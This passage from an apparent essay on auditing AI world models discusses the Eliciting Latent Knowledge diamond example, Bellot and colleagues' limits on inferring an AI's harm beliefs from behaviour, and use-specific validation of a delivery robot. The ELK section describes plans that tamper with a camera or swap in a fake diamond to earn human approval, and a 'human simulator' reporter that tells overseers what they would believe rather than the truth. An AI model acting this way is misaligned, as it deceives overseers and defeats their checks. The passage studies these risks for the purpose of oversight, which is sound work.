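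Wentworth thinks some concepts have counterparts. "Tree" names a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an alien could notice that studying one tree gives information about others. The same is probably true of a foot. Harm is less certain to have a counterpart because it depends on people's choice of a default action and a measure of wellbeing, and a model can predict the corridor perfectly without either.

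Even when the model contains the right concept, a probe may find a different one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans that look good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's internal state. They consider training it on simple cases where people know the answer.

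Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator infers from the internal state whether the diamond is there, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training cases contain no such videos because nobody could label them correctly.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, a probe that reproduces the annotators' judgements. Suppose annotators miss 5 of 100 contacts with a foot because the parcel hides them. The human simulator agrees with all 100 labels, while a probe that detects every contact agrees with only 95. Using a linear probe may not avoid the problem, because a model trained to predict video has to represent how things will look, and appearance may be the easiest thing to read.

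An auditor can catch some probes that have learned only what annotators would notice by putting a force sensor in a dummy's shoe and staging contacts that the camera can't see. Such a probe will miss those contacts. This test works only where the auditor has better evidence than the annotators had, but Christiano and colleagues worry about plans too complicated for any human to check. They deliberately look for worst cases, so their argument shows that training on human labels could produce this kind of probe, which they call a human simulator, but not how often it would.

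### What behaviour alone reveals

An auditor without access to the latent state has to infer a system's beliefs from its behavior. Bellot and colleagues work out the limits of this inference under generous assumptions: the system's beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in its training environment, it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and observers can measure that utility. They use the counterfactual measure of harm described earlier, simplified so that each person is either well off or not.

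Nobody can observe the same person under both actions, so observers can only put upper and lower limits on the harm the system expects. The expected harm is at least the drop, if any, in the share of people who are well off when the system takes the action instead of the default. It is at most the share who are well off under the default or the share who are badly off under the action, whichever is smaller. If half the people are well off under each action, the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.5. For the earlier treatment with the fatal allergy, the range is 0 to 0.2, which matches the possible allergy patterns.

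Bellot and colleagues' theorem is more favourable to auditors than their introduction, which says that an AI's beliefs about harm provably can't be inferred from its behaviour. The theorem allows a range of possible beliefs, and that range can be narrow. For example, if 99% of people are well off when a robot waits and 60% when it drives on, a system with correct beliefs must expect driving on to harm between 39% and 40% of them.

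Bellot and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour places no constraint on its beliefs about fairness, meaning whether someone would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They also prove that if the system learns that some part of its environment will change, but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision it might make. Evidence from several environments narrows the possibilities, but if the system pursues a proxy and observers know nothing about how that proxy relates to the utility they measure, its behaviour doesn't reveal what it will do in a new environment.

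As Bellot and colleagues point out, these results strengthen the case for inspecting world models directly. But inspection doesn't always settle the question about harm. As with the counterfactual rollouts, an auditor can get different harm estimates from the same model by pairing its random draws differently. Inspection helps more if the model represents a shared cause, such as the allergy.

### Validating a model for a stated use

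An auditor can ask whether a model is good enough for one particular use instead of certifying that it is neutral. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) proposes this as part of a framework for overseeing AI. Anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned environment would first have to show that the environment is valid for its intended use. This duty would apply to any type of model whose output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate that others rely on.

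The deployer has to state what the model must represent for this use and what real-world evidence shows that it does. They also have to state when the model stops being reliable, what happens when the system reaches that point, and whether anyone has independently tested whether results carry over to real conditions. They have to identify who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment.

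For the delivery robot, the stated use might be "carrying parcels at up to 1 metre per second in the corridors of one office building, in normal lighting, with adults present, using this planner and this cost function". This description determines which variables to probe, which collisions to simulate and which plans to sample. It also fixes the weight given to injury, which a certificate of neutrality would have to leave open, so the validation can cover the robot's behaviour as well as the contents of its model.

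The statement also contains assumptions that may stop being true. If the lighting fails, the robot has to detect the change and, as Zou points out, determine what it means for safety. A forecast that fits the usual conditions isn't enough, because the robot must account for how the risk changes when visibility gets worse.

Validating for one use gives up much of what made a neutral model attractive. A new building, planner or cost function needs a new validation, although some of the evidence may carry over if the new goal weighs the same outcomes differently. Variables that nobody listed remain untested. Validation still requires value judgements, because someone has to choose the use, the acceptable risk and the people whose injuries count. It also doesn't stop someone from copying the model and running it with a cost function that rewards injury.
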